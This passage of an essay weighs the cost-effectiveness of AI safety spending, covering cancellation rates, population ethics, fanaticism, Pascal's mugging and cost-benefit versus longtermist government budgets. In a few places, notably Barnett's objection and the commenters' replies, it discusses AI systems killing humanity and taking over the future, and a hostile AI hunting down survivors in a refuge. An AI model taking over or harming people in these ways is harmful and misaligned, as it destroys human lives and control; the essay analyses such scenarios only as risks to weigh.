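Even if the future is long, the effects of what we do now may not last. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* models this with a yearly rate, *r*, of events that cancel the effect of an earlier action. If we prevent an extinction today, a later extinction would cancel the benefit, and so would the arrival of another intelligent species that would have taken our place. The chance that the action still makes a difference after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). At a rate of 0.1% a year, that chance is 37% after a thousand years and almost zero after ten thousand.

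Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to work on humanity's survival. He supposes that humanity could raise its probability of survival by one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to that goal for a thousand years. The share of that labour that $1 million buys would have a two-in-100-trillion chance of making the difference, an estimate he considers far too pessimistic. He also counts no benefits of survival from the first thousand years, which leaves out any benefit to people alive today.

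On these assumptions, spending on survival wins if humanity settles other stars and the cancelling rate is below about 0.0135% a year. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below about one in 80 million a year, which Tarsney calls extremely demanding. But that limit depends heavily on his deliberately harsh inputs. It rises to 0.6% a year if $1 million buys a one-in-10-billion chance and the future Earth holds a hundred times as much value as today's.

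Tarsney's own reply is that nobody knows the rate, and that this uncertainty favours the long future. Suppose we are 99% sure that the rate is 1% a year, which makes the effect last 100 years on average. We give the other 1% to a rate of 0.001% a year, which makes it last 100,000 years. The overall average is then about 1,100 years, and more than nine tenths of that comes from the 1% chance of the lower rate. The argument from the long future therefore survives this challenge, but it will not reassure a decision-maker who refuses to stake much on small probabilities.

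### Whether AI would leave the future empty

In Tarsney's example, the goal is for the part of the universe we can reach to contain an intelligent civilisation. An AI that killed everyone and then settled the stars might meet that goal. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) bases an objection on a difference between AI and other dangers. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, but AI systems able to destroy humanity would probably survive and build their own civilisation. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive but would not remove intelligent life from the future.

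If Barnett is right, the multiplier for AI takeover is close to 1, and nearly all of the residual disappears. The present-person case is unchanged, and Barnett accepts it and uses it to weigh delays. He would delay AI by a year to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to lower it by one point, because nearly a billion people would die waiting for better medicine.

Denkenberger, a commenter on the post, replied that Barnett's argument works only if a future run by AI would be almost exactly as valuable as one run by people. With the 100 trillion figure, even a 1% difference in value leaves a multiplier of 126. Barnett answered that preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. Denkenberger said that a later takeover would have to be virtually certain for this to matter, since even a small chance of lasting human control is worth a great deal.

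Together, the two doubts can remove most of the multiplier. If AI's future would be 99% as good as ours, and preventing a takeover has only a 1% chance of lasting, the multiplier falls from 12,500 to about 2. The multiplier could fall below 1 if AI systems would make better use of the future than people would. Barnett thinks it is confused to assume that only biological minds can have experiences that matter. Another commenter doubted that AI minds would resemble ours enough to build a civilisation.

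The objection applies only to some kinds of AI catastrophe. Toby Tremlett, also commenting, pointed out that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon before AI systems could keep themselves running. If the weapon killed everyone, the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too, leaving the future as empty as after an extinction-level asteroid impact. A careful estimate would therefore use separate multipliers for misuse and takeover, weighted by each one's share of the risk.

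### Whether an extra life is worth a death prevented

All of these multipliers treat a life that never begins as a loss comparable to a death. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, debates this with himself in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good*. One side argues that a person who never exists has not lost anything, so making her existence more likely does not benefit her. The other side raises two problems with being neutral about whether extra people exist.

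Suppose a future has 5 billion people whose lives rate 8 out of 10. If adding people is neutral, then raising those lives to 8.1 and adding 5 billion people at 7 looks like an improvement. Giving all 10 billion a life of 8 then seems better still, since it costs the better-off a little and helps the others a lot. But the result is the original future with twice as many people, which is no better than the original if adding people is neutral.

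The other problem concerns bad lives. Most people think it would be good to prevent a society in which people suffer so much that they wish they had never been born. If preventing bad lives is good but creating good ones has no value, then any chance of such a society makes extinction look attractive. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a huge flourishing civilisation and a 1% chance of an equally huge miserable one. Someone who still wants humanity to survive must think that a good life is at least about 1% as good as a miserable one is bad.

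A strong reply from the sceptical side is that, if extra lives count fully, enough barely good lives would outweigh any amount of horrible suffering. Philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy all of our intuitions about population, so a contradiction in one view does not show that the opposite view is right. Karnofsky's sceptical side suggests that extra lives may matter less beyond a certain point. If he had $1 billion and these arguments were his only reason to act, he would spend a chunk of it on existential risk, but probably not most of it.

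Even with a small weight on each extra life, the multiplier is large if there are enough lives. With 100 trillion future people and a weight of 1%, it is 126. A limit on how much extra lives can matter in total would keep the multiplier low however long the future lasted, perhaps at a figure like Jones's 3.

### The multiplier a programme needs

At superforecaster-level risk, several programmes need to count far fewer than trillions of future lives to break even. The table assumes a 0.38% risk of extinction, spread evenly to 2100. The last column shows how many years of future births, at 100 million a year worldwide, would have to count as much as present lives for each programme to break even.

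| Programme | Benefit to people alive now | Multiplier needed | Years of births needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift of $1 billion that removes 1% of the risk | $820 million | 1.2 | 10 |
| Gift of $3 billion that removes 1% of the risk | $820 million | 3.7 | 115 |
| Gift of $100 billion that removes 1% of the risk | $820 million | 122 | 5,200 |
| $400 billion of public money that removes 10% of the decade's risk | $48 billion | 8.3 | 470 |

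At Greaves and MacAskill's price, the case for the first gift needs only the wider person-affecting view that Lewis describes, and no view about people who might never exist. Counting the deaths of people born before the catastrophe, as that view does, raises the value of the programme from $820 million to $1.5 billion. Karnofsky's sceptical side could accept counting those deaths.

For the programme to be worth Lifland's price of $3 billion, the donor also has to count the people whose births the catastrophe would prevent in about the first 80 years after it. Ordinary concern for descendants justifies most of that price. If she counts everyone born in the next 60 years, roughly her children's and grandchildren's generations, the programme is worth about $2 billion. If she adds her great-grandchildren's generation and the next, it is worth $3 billion.

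Both gifts still pass under Thorstad's pessimistic assumptions. Even if the total risk from all dangers is 20% a century, his model gives an expected future of five centuries, or about 50 billion lives, and removing 1% of the AI risk is worth $9.5 billion to a donor. Barnett's objection is more serious here, because it would remove the unborn generations from the count if AI simply replaced them. The $1 billion gift would still pass in that case, but the $3 billion gift would fail.

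The case for the public programme depends on counting close to five centuries of future Americans, which is more than most people mean by caring about the next few generations. It also depends on the government not discounting those generations at its usual rate. A benefit a century away counts for about 1/870 of its value at a discount rate of 7% a year, and about 1/19 at 3%, so at either rate people not yet born add little to the case.

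The row with Lewis's price of $100 billion is the only one that depends on a long future in the longtermists' sense. To justify that price, a donor would have to value people born over the next 5,200 years as much as people alive today, and believe that the total risk of extinction will average less than about 2% a century over that time.

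## Whether relying on the long future is fanatical

When benefits to living people do not justify an AI safety programme, the remaining case for it multiplies a small probability by the enormous value of the long-term future. Many people distrust this step, because a large enough future can make up for any probability above zero. Someone could then justify funding a nearly hopeless project by claiming that it might benefit enough future people. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the view that every such gamble is worth taking.

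Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it by comparing two options. A safe option produces a modest value *v* for certain. A risky option produces a value *V* with probability ε, and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the claim that

**for every *v* and every ε above zero, some finite *V* makes the risky option better.**

The definition covers every probability, however small, so a fanatic must accept odds of one in a trillion, or one in 10^100, if the prize is large enough. Someone who gives up a sure benefit for a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving a city need not be a fanatic, because they might refuse to gamble on much smaller chances.

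Expected value theory, which ranks options by probability times value, implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. A risky option that yields *V* with probability ε ranks above a safe option that yields *v* whenever *V* is larger than *v* ÷ ε. If the safe option saves 100 lives and ε is one in a million, the risky option ranks higher if it would save more than 100 million lives.

### Pascal's mugging

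The best-known example is "Pascal's mugging", a story that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Bostrom retold as a dialogue in a 2009 paper of the same title. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance at about 1 in 1,000 and refuses. When the mugger promises 2,000 times the contents, Pascal says he finds this much less likely and refuses again.

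The mugger then claims to have magical powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal's 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. By his own figures, Pascal can expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal could refuse the mugger as long as he thought larger promises were less likely to be kept. He lost the argument when he agreed to give promises of every size the same probability. We could make the same mistake about the long future by giving a future of 100 trillion people the same probability as one of 100 billion. The larger future is less likely because humanity would have to survive much longer.

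Some critics think longtermists are in Pascal's position. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to "plausible facts about the long-term future" and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it, rather than to magic. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) makes a similar point about Bostrom's early work on space settlement. Bostrom's cautious estimate implied that lowering existential risk by one in a trillion trillion would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly. Anyone who acted on that would almost certainly sacrifice 100,000 people for nothing, which Russell says "seems fanatical".

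### Which probability has to be tiny

The superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction by 2100 is not tiny in this sense. People insure against much smaller risks. But a donor can only choose whether to lower the risk. If $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, it has a 0.0038% chance of preventing extinction by 2100, or about 1 in 26,000. If each dollar is equally effective, $1 million has a chance of about 1 in 26 million.

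| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 1 in 260 |
| A $1 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 26,000 |
| A $1 million share of that programme prevents it | 1 in 26 million |
| $1 million secures humanity's survival, in Tarsney's harsh example | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Pascal's mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| The risk reduction that Russell calls fanatical | 1 in a trillion trillion |

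The $1 billion programme is about 400 billion times as likely to succeed as the mugger is to pay. It will still almost certainly make no difference, but people often accept that when the stakes are high. Russell describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but misses her mother's birthday party because it might be Covid-19 and her grandfather will be there. Her staying home probably protects no one, but few people would call her a fanatic.

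The $1 million share needs a different defence, and supporters often compare it with voting. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry for effective altruists, argues that the case for working on such risks is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Suppose that one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and that the better result is worth $100 to each of 300 million people. The expected benefit of voting is then $3,000, which easily justifies spending an hour to vote.

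The comparison does show that a small contribution to a worthwhile effort can be worthwhile. A thousand donors who each give $1 million together fund the $1 billion programme. If the programme is a good use of money, it would be odd to call each of its donors a fanatic.

But voters together are certain to decide an election, while AI safety donors together may still have only a small chance of mattering. If every billion dollars removed 1% of the risk, the $1.85 billion that donors expect to commit in 2026 would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of preventing extinction. Ten years of spending at that rate would raise the chance to about 1 in 1,400, and removing all the risk would raise it to at most 1 in 260. These odds are still much closer to those of ordinary precautions than to those of the mugger's offer.

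Wilkinson discusses another reason to refuse long shots, from the philosopher Bradley Monton. People often defend expected value by pointing out that gains and losses average out over many gambles. Monton replies that each of us lives only once and makes too few choices for very unlikely gains ever to arrive. Wilkinson accepts this for choices about one's own life, but thinks it is weaker for moral choices, because countless people make them and some of their long shots will succeed.

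Wilkinson's answer gives only limited support to AI safety donors. Their gifts all help to prevent the same extinction, so the gifts are not independent gambles. The world would need about 26,000 unrelated programmes with the same odds to expect one success. At $1 billion each, they would cost $26 trillion, almost a year of American GDP. A donor therefore cannot count on there being enough such gambles for one to succeed. She has to think that a 1-in-26,000 chance is worth funding for its own sake, as Kayla does.

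### The price of refusing

A donor could say that some probabilities are too small to bother with. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that any such rule has awkward consequences. They imagine a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%. He then keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%.

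After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 happy years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night. Every single trade seemed good, but the result seems terrible. There are three ways out:

- **Fanaticism**, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness: all the trades were good, and the last ticket really is better than the first.
- **Timidity**: at some point the person should refuse a trade, because no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
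- **Intransitivity**: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

These are the only possibilities because, if the person should accept every trade and "better than" carries over from each ticket to the next, the last ticket must be better than the first. Most philosophers are reluctant to deny that "better than" carries over in this way, so the choice is usually between fanaticism and timidity.

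Someone who chooses timidity still has to decide where to stop. The devil's probability falls to 1 in 26,000 after about 10,200 trades, to 1 in 26 million after about 17,100, and to the odds of Pascal's mugger after about 36,800. Someone who stops at 20,000 trades, where the chance is about 1 in 490 million, can therefore reject fanaticism and still fund either the $1 billion programme or a $1 million share of it.

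Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which a timid person has to refuse a trade that looks excellent. Suppose she thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. We can get from the first prospect to the second in small steps. Each step multiplies the number of lives saved by ten in 99 of every 100 winning cases, and reduces it by one in the remaining case, which is the same case every time. After 1,000 steps, the prospect is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and nothing otherwise. Since she thinks this is no better than the prospect she started with, she has to refuse at least one of the steps.

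### Lives in a distant galaxy

Timidity also makes the best choice depend on events that nobody can affect. In an example adapted from a proof by Russell, we can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-four chance of saving five, decided by the roll of a four-sided die. The same roll determines how many happy people live in a distant galaxy that we can never influence.

| Roll of the die | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
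|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People in the distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the risky option | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4 with the safe option, and 1, 2, 3 or 5 with the risky option. The risky option is therefore at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach 5. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and almost all of them accept that it makes an option better.

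If people in a distant galaxy are irrelevant to our choice, the risky option must also be better without them. So a one-in-four chance of saving five people is better than saving one for certain. The same reasoning works however long the odds, so a 1-in-26,000 chance of saving 26,001 people is also better than saving one for certain. Someone who prefers saving one person for certain has to say that the people in the distant galaxy affect which option is better.

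Wilkinson's version of the argument extends an objection from population ethics to risk. Philosophers object to theories on which the number of happy ancient Egyptians affects whether we should have children now. In Wilkinson's case, we are very uncertain how many good lives there were in ancient Egypt, and that number has no bearing on whether our gamble succeeds. If the uncertainty is wide enough, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one once we add the value of those lives to both. Someone who denies fanaticism then has to prefer the risky option because she knows too little ancient history, and might prefer the safe one if she knew more.

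The uncertainty is wide enough if its spread is about *v* ÷ ε. For a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1-in-26,000 chance of a larger prize, that is about 26,000 lives. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is wide enough to justify many gambles with probabilities as low as one in a billion, and probably lower. Chances of 1 in 26,000 and 1 in 26 million are both well above that. If Tarsney is right, people who add up all the good in the universe should accept such gambles when the prize is large enough, whether or not fanaticism is true.

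Wilkinson then moves the story to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have much more left to discover. Suppose years of research would reveal exactly how many good lives people led there. Someone who denies fanaticism knows that, whatever she finds, she will conclude that the risky option is no better. But until she does the research, she has to judge it better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

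### Russell's reply

Russell doubts both arguments because the principles behind them lead to contradictions. The die example relies on the principle that distant lives never affect a comparison. He tests this principle with lotteries that have no largest prize. We flip a coin until it lands heads. Lottery W creates 2 happy lives if heads comes on the first flip, 4 if it comes on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds, but each creates one fewer life than W, so both are worse than W.

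If distant lives never affect a comparison, a copy of W here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But Russell links X and Y with one extra coin toss. On heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one life fewer than two copies of W would. On tails, X and Y swap. The odds of each prize are the same as before, yet X and Y together always create as many lives as two copies of W. The pair cannot be both worse than the two copies and equal to them, so the principle that distant lives never affect a comparison cannot hold without exception.

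He has a similar objection to the Indus Valley argument. It relies on the principle that if we would judge one option no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. But fanatics violate this principle. For them, a lottery like W is better than any prize it can give, because its expected value is infinite. Suppose a second, independent lottery has the same chances as W, but each prize is one life larger. By stochastic dominance, it is better than W. Yet once a fanatic learns its result, say 1,025 lives, she would rather have W, which is still unplayed, and she knows in advance that this will be so whatever the result. Wilkinson therefore cannot use the principle to support fanaticism, because together with stochastic dominance it implies that fanaticism is false.

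Russell does not claim to have refuted fanaticism. If we apply the first principle only to options with finitely many possible results, the contradiction disappears and the argument for fanaticism works again. But he asks why anyone should trust the limited version once the general one has failed. He thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the premises of the Egypt argument against Russell and others.

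The limited version is the one that matters for AI safety, because a calculation that caps the future at 100 trillion people has finitely many results, as does the 26,000-sided die. Russell's contradiction does not apply directly to the die example, though it weakens the intuition behind it. The example is still a fair reason to accept a 1-in-26,000 chance when the prize is big enough, but a much weaker reason to accept every probability, however small, because the intuition has already failed in extreme cases.

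### Putting a ceiling on value

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has a ceiling. If preventing extinction can never be worth more than ten times the lives of everyone alive, the earlier gifts of $1 billion and $3 billion would still pass, since they need multipliers of 1.2 and 3.7. The $100 billion gift would fail, since it needs 122. A ceiling therefore limits the longtermist residual without removing it, and which gifts pass depends on how high the ceiling is.

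Any ceiling on value has some odd consequences. If good lives anywhere count towards it, wonderful events in remote galaxies could bring the total close to the ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then be almost worthless, just because life had gone well somewhere else long ago.

Timid people also take some strange long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that life has always been good. Its people can choose between two policies. One would help everyone alive a little if the historians are right. The other would help only a few people, and only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a horrible past is true. If value has a ceiling, the second policy can be better, because a good past already puts the world near the ceiling, where extra benefits add almost nothing.

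Russell gives a formula that avoids the dependence on known distant events, since adding a fixed number of distant lives to every option never changes the ranking. Its utility for *n* units of good is −2^(−*n*), which approaches zero as *n* grows, so no chance of a huge gain can be worth very much. But utility has no lower limit. One unit of loss has a utility of −2, compared with −1 for no loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10 units has an expected utility of about −2.02, so it is slightly worse than losing one unit for certain. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 units is worse still. Someone who uses this formula is therefore still fanatical about losses, though not about gains. Using it may change little for AI safety, since most people regard extinction as a loss.

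### Ignoring small probabilities

Another approach places no limit on value but treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714, the naturalist Buffon later in the same century, and Monton has recently defended it. It is appealing because it implies that Pascal should not give the mugger his wallet.

The simple version fails because we can always describe a result in more detail. A one-in-two chance of ten happy years can also be described as thousands of small chances of slightly different decades, each of which may fall below the cut-off. To avoid this, Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting, in which we rank the possible results from worst to best and give almost no weight to the extremes at either end that are less likely than the cut-off. Their illustrative cut-off is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

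Under tail discounting, a reduction in extinction risk counts if the baseline risk exceeds the cut-off, however small the reduction is. The $1 billion programme lowers the probability of extinction from 0.38% to 0.3762%. Both figures are hundreds of times the cut-off, so the rule does not ignore extinction, and the reduction counts in full. The same is true of the $1 million share, although its reduction is a thousand times smaller.

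The programme fails the cut-off only if a donor applies it to her own chance of changing the result. The full $1 billion programme has a 1 in 26,000 chance and passes, but a $1 million share has a 1 in 26 million chance and fails. If a thousand donors each reasoned this way, they would fund nothing, although their combined donations would pay for a programme that passes. The donor's own effect is therefore a poor place to apply the cut-off, because any good programme would then count as worthless once its cost was divided among enough people.

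Tail discounting does remove two parts of the long-future case. In 2022 the superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, which is below the 1-in-100,000 cut-off, so a programme aimed only at that risk would count for almost nothing. The rule also excludes any enormous future with a probability below the cut-off. A donor who uses it can still count a future of a few thousand years while ignoring the settlement of distant galaxies, if she thinks settlement is that unlikely.

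The cut-off is hard to defend. A chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a very slightly larger chance, just above it, of creating one good life. If the cut-off is 0.00001, a probability of 0.000011 counts in full and one of 0.000009 counts for almost nothing, and no fact about the world explains the difference.

### Why fanatics would not fund AI safety

According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a forum post about Wilkinson's paper, Greaves and MacAskill rank objections to fanaticism among the strongest against strong longtermism. In one reply, they cite Wilkinson and suggest that perhaps we should be fanatical on balance. Accepting fanaticism would seem to protect the longtermist conclusion from doubts about probability.

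This reply would also justify bets that seem unreasonable. In an example Wilkinson calls Dyson's Wager, a donor has $2,000 that could either prevent one death from malaria or fund research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research might allow infinitely many happy lives if the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not. Wilkinson thinks we should accept that funding the research is better, however small the chance.

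Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism, although defined only in terms of finite prizes, implies that any chance of an infinite prize, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite benefit. They call this infinity obsession. Under fanaticism, for any guaranteed finite benefit and any small probability, some finite prize at that probability is better than the benefit. An infinite prize at the same probability is better still.

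A fanatic would therefore compare AI safety with positronium research as well as with mosquito nets. An AI safety programme that protects 100 trillion future lives has a finite payoff, so she would prefer any chance of infinitely many lives. She might still fund AI safety if she thought it gave the best chance of an infinite future, but the 1-in-26,000 figure and the 100 trillion people would no longer be her reasons. Supporters of AI safety have a better argument if it does not require them to accept every long shot.

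*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the choice between fanaticism and timidity. It argues that people can sometimes violate a formal theory without being irrational, and that if the theory leads to paradox, "so much the worse" for the theory. This is reasonable advice about the devil's last ticket. It helps less with a 1-in-26,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, because the donor still has to choose, and the numbers are close to those that insurers and safety regulators handle.

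### Two other complaints

People often use "Pascal's mugging" for two other objections to longtermism. One is that the probabilities are made up, which is different from saying that they are tiny. The chance of winning a lottery is tiny, but anyone can calculate it. If a stranger guesses that a bridge has a one-in-four chance of collapsing, that probability is large but may have no basis.

The 1-in-26,000 figure is open to this complaint, because nobody has measured whether $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. In Russell (2022), *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his expected utilities, and the two consider how far this would protect him from future muggers. The effect of such mistakes depends on how much value a donor puts on the future. If she counts one future generation, her multiplier is 2 and the gift needs a multiplier of 1.2 to pass,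 so it fails if the estimated risk reduction is more than about 1.7 times too high. If she counts 100 trillion people, the gift still passes even if the estimate is 10,000 times too high.

In the second case, the estimate hardly matters, so better evidence about what AI safety work achieves would rarely change her mind. Made-up probabilities are therefore most dangerous when the value is enormous, but they are also dangerous when nobody knows whether a project helps or harms. Pascal might have said that some other stranger was just as likely to reward him for refusing, which would have cancelled out the chances. A donor needs some evidence that a project is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

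The other complaint is that longtermism asks too much of people living now. In *Against Jackpot-Longtermism*, the media scholar Dave Karpf objects that longtermists prioritise existential risk "to the exclusion of all other types of risk", such as poverty, racism, public health and climate change. He also thinks that rich supporters of longtermism use it to excuse harm to people alive today. His title refers to the Jackpot, a slow disaster in William Gibson's novels that kills 80% of humanity. A longtermist who expects the survivors to recover would think it far less bad than extinction.

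Karpf's objection does not depend on the probabilities being small. Suppose a government could save 100 trillion future people, with certainty, by letting a million people die today. Many people would still refuse. Conversely, someone who gives a dollar for a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of a vast future may be a fanatic, but she has sacrificed almost nothing.

Karpf does not reject all spending on existential risk either. He says that of course we should guard against it, but he wants a discount rate on the future that rises with time, so that people 50 years from now count for much more than people 750 years from now. Like a ceiling, this would lower the multiplier. Gifts could still pass if the case for them needs only the next few generations, but not if it needs thousands of years. His doubt that artificial general intelligence will ever exist is an objection to the baseline risk. How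 much a democracy may ask of its citizens for the sake of future people is a separate question.

### When the charge holds

An AI safety proposal is fanatical when its chance of success is extremely small and only an immense future can make up for that. The table compares four proposals using the superforecasters' 2022 figures. The last column shows how many years of future births would have to count as much as present lives for each proposal to match global health charities.

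| Proposal | Chance that it changes the outcome | Multiplier needed | Years of births needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion removes 1% of the 0.38% risk | 1 in 26,000 | 1.2 | 10 |
| $100 billion removes 1% of the 0.38% risk | 1 in 26,000 | 122 | 5,200 |
| $1 billion removes 1% of the one-in-a-million risk by 2030 | 1 in 100 million | 2,500 | 200,000 |
| $1 million for a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance | 1 in a trillion | 25,000 | 2 million |

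The first proposal is not fanatical, because it needs only slightly more than the benefit to people alive today. The second depends heavily on the future, but its odds are no worse than the first's. Its problem is the price, so someone can reject it by saying that $100 billion is too much to pay for a 1-in-26,000 chance, without needing a theory of tiny probabilities.

In the last two rows, the odds get worse while the proposals need a longer future, which is itself unlikely. If the total risk of extinction is 0.1% a century, humanity has a 14% chance of lasting the 200,000 years that the third proposal needs, and about a 1-in-490-million chance of lasting the 2 million years that the fourth needs. A supporter of the fourth could reply that humanity might spread to other planets and reach the same number of people much sooner. But this argument would multiply a one-in-a-trillion chance by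 a guess about space settlement, which is very close to the mugger's offer. The third proposal is a borderline case. Someone who refuses only odds worse than one in a billion could accept it, but it fails if the cut-off is 1 in 100,000 or if the future is worth less than 2,500 times the present population.

A decision-maker can check a proposal in the same way, by estimating the chance that the whole programme changes the outcome, without dividing it by the number of donors, and then finding the multiplier the proposal needs. If a few generations are enough, the charge of fanaticism fails, even if each donor's own chance of mattering is one in millions. If the proposal needs hundreds of thousands of years of future people, she should check whether it still passes when she lowers the probability of such a future to match its length. If it passes only when she leaves that probability unchanged,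 accepting it repeats Pascal's mistake.

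## What each view would fund when the risk is low

As the risk of an AI catastrophe falls, a longtermist and someone who counts only present people would fund increasingly different work. Shulman and Thornley compare two governments. One follows a cost-benefit policy and funds every measure against catastrophe whose benefits to its citizens exceed its cost. The other follows a strong longtermist policy, based on the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. They expect the longtermist government's budget to differ in three ways:

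- It would pay for goods that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects, above all refuges.
- It would spend more on AI and pandemics, including on measures that fail a cost-benefit test.
- It would give nuclear war a lower priority.

### Refuges and nuclear war

A refuge is a large, well-equipped shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. Suppose one costs $1.65 billion, holds 10,000 people and has a one-in-ten chance of working. At the superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction, it saves about four present lives in expectation, at more than $400 million each, or about 30 times the health department's value of a statistical life. But it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.038 percentage points, which saves 38 billion lives in expectation on the cautious estimate of 100 trillion future lives.

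Refuges would protect people better from some AI dangers than from others. A shelter might keep out a pathogen designed with AI's help, but a hostile AI system could search for the occupants.

Nuclear war is a lower priority because it could kill billions but is unlikely to end humanity. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5%, and the chance that nuclear war destroys humanity's long-term potential at 0.1%.

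A low AI risk can change which danger should get funding first. Superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to cause extinction. A longtermist would therefore put AI first. For someone who counts only present people, the order depends on how many people die in the disasters that leave survivors. If those disasters kill a third of humanity on average, nuclear war causes about 1.4 times as many expected deaths as AI. If the AI experts' 3% risk of extinction is right, AI comes first on both views.

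A longtermist would still spend something on preventing nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley point out that such a war would leave the survivors more vulnerable to other catastrophes, and that it might worsen the societies that shape the future.

### How much a cost-benefit policy would miss

Despite these differences, Shulman and Thornley claim that a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one. They give two reasons.

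The two policies currently have similar priorities, because many of the best ways to reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and early detection of new pathogens, are also cheap ways to save the lives of people alive today.

The other is that extra spending has steeply diminishing returns. The most effective measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and they leave less risk for the remaining measures to reduce. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the chance of an outbreak, and better detection could halve the chance that it spreads out of control. The first measure adopted would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but the second would remove only 0.25.

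Both reasons are weaker when the risk is low, because fewer measures pass the cost-benefit test. Suppose money can remove at most half of the coming decade's AI extinction risk. Removing the first tenth of the risk costs $10 billion, and each further tenth costs twice as much as the one before, so removing half costs $310 billion. A strong longtermist government would spend the full amount. A cost-benefit government would pay for another tenth only if it were worth more to living Americans than it cost, using the earlier cautious value of $94 billion per basis point of risk removed. The table spreads the risk evenly to 2100, except in the last row.

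| Extinction risk by 2100 | Value of removing a tenth of the decade's risk | What a cost-benefit government spends | Share of the longtermist government's risk reduction it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts) | $385 billion | $310 billion | 100% |
| 1% | $127 billion | $150 billion | 80% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $48 billion | $70 billion | 60% |
| 0.1% | $13 billion | $10 billion | 20% |
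| 0.38%, with the 2022 dates | $8 billion | nothing | 0% |

Shulman and Thornley's claim therefore holds if the risk is as high as they assume, but not if it is at or below the superforecasters' figure. More generous official values narrow the gap but don't close it. With the health department's $14.1 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the cost-benefit government achieves 80% of the possible reduction when the risk is 0.38%, and 40% when it is 0.1%.

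The absolute gap is small in every row. At 0.38%, the cost-benefit government leaves about one basis point of risk that the longtermist government would remove. But one basis point is worth 10 billion future lives on the cautious estimate, so a strong longtermist would not consider the two policies nearly equal.

The gap is much wider in smaller and poorer countries. Commenting on a draft of the chapter, Ord pointed out that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and that its government values a life about a fifth as much. The same reduction in risk is therefore worth about one twenty-fifth as much to Britain. In the example, the British government would buy none of the reduction at 0.38%, and only the first tenth at 3%.

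Shulman and Thornley answer that countries could share the cost. Ord replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach. Thornley hopes that agreements on AI will be more like the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, whose measures were worthwhile for the United States even if it acted alone.

### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should not ask governments to go beyond a cost-benefit policy, even if that policy misses much of the possible risk reduction. Their reason is that a strong longtermist policy is democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt it and keep it in place.

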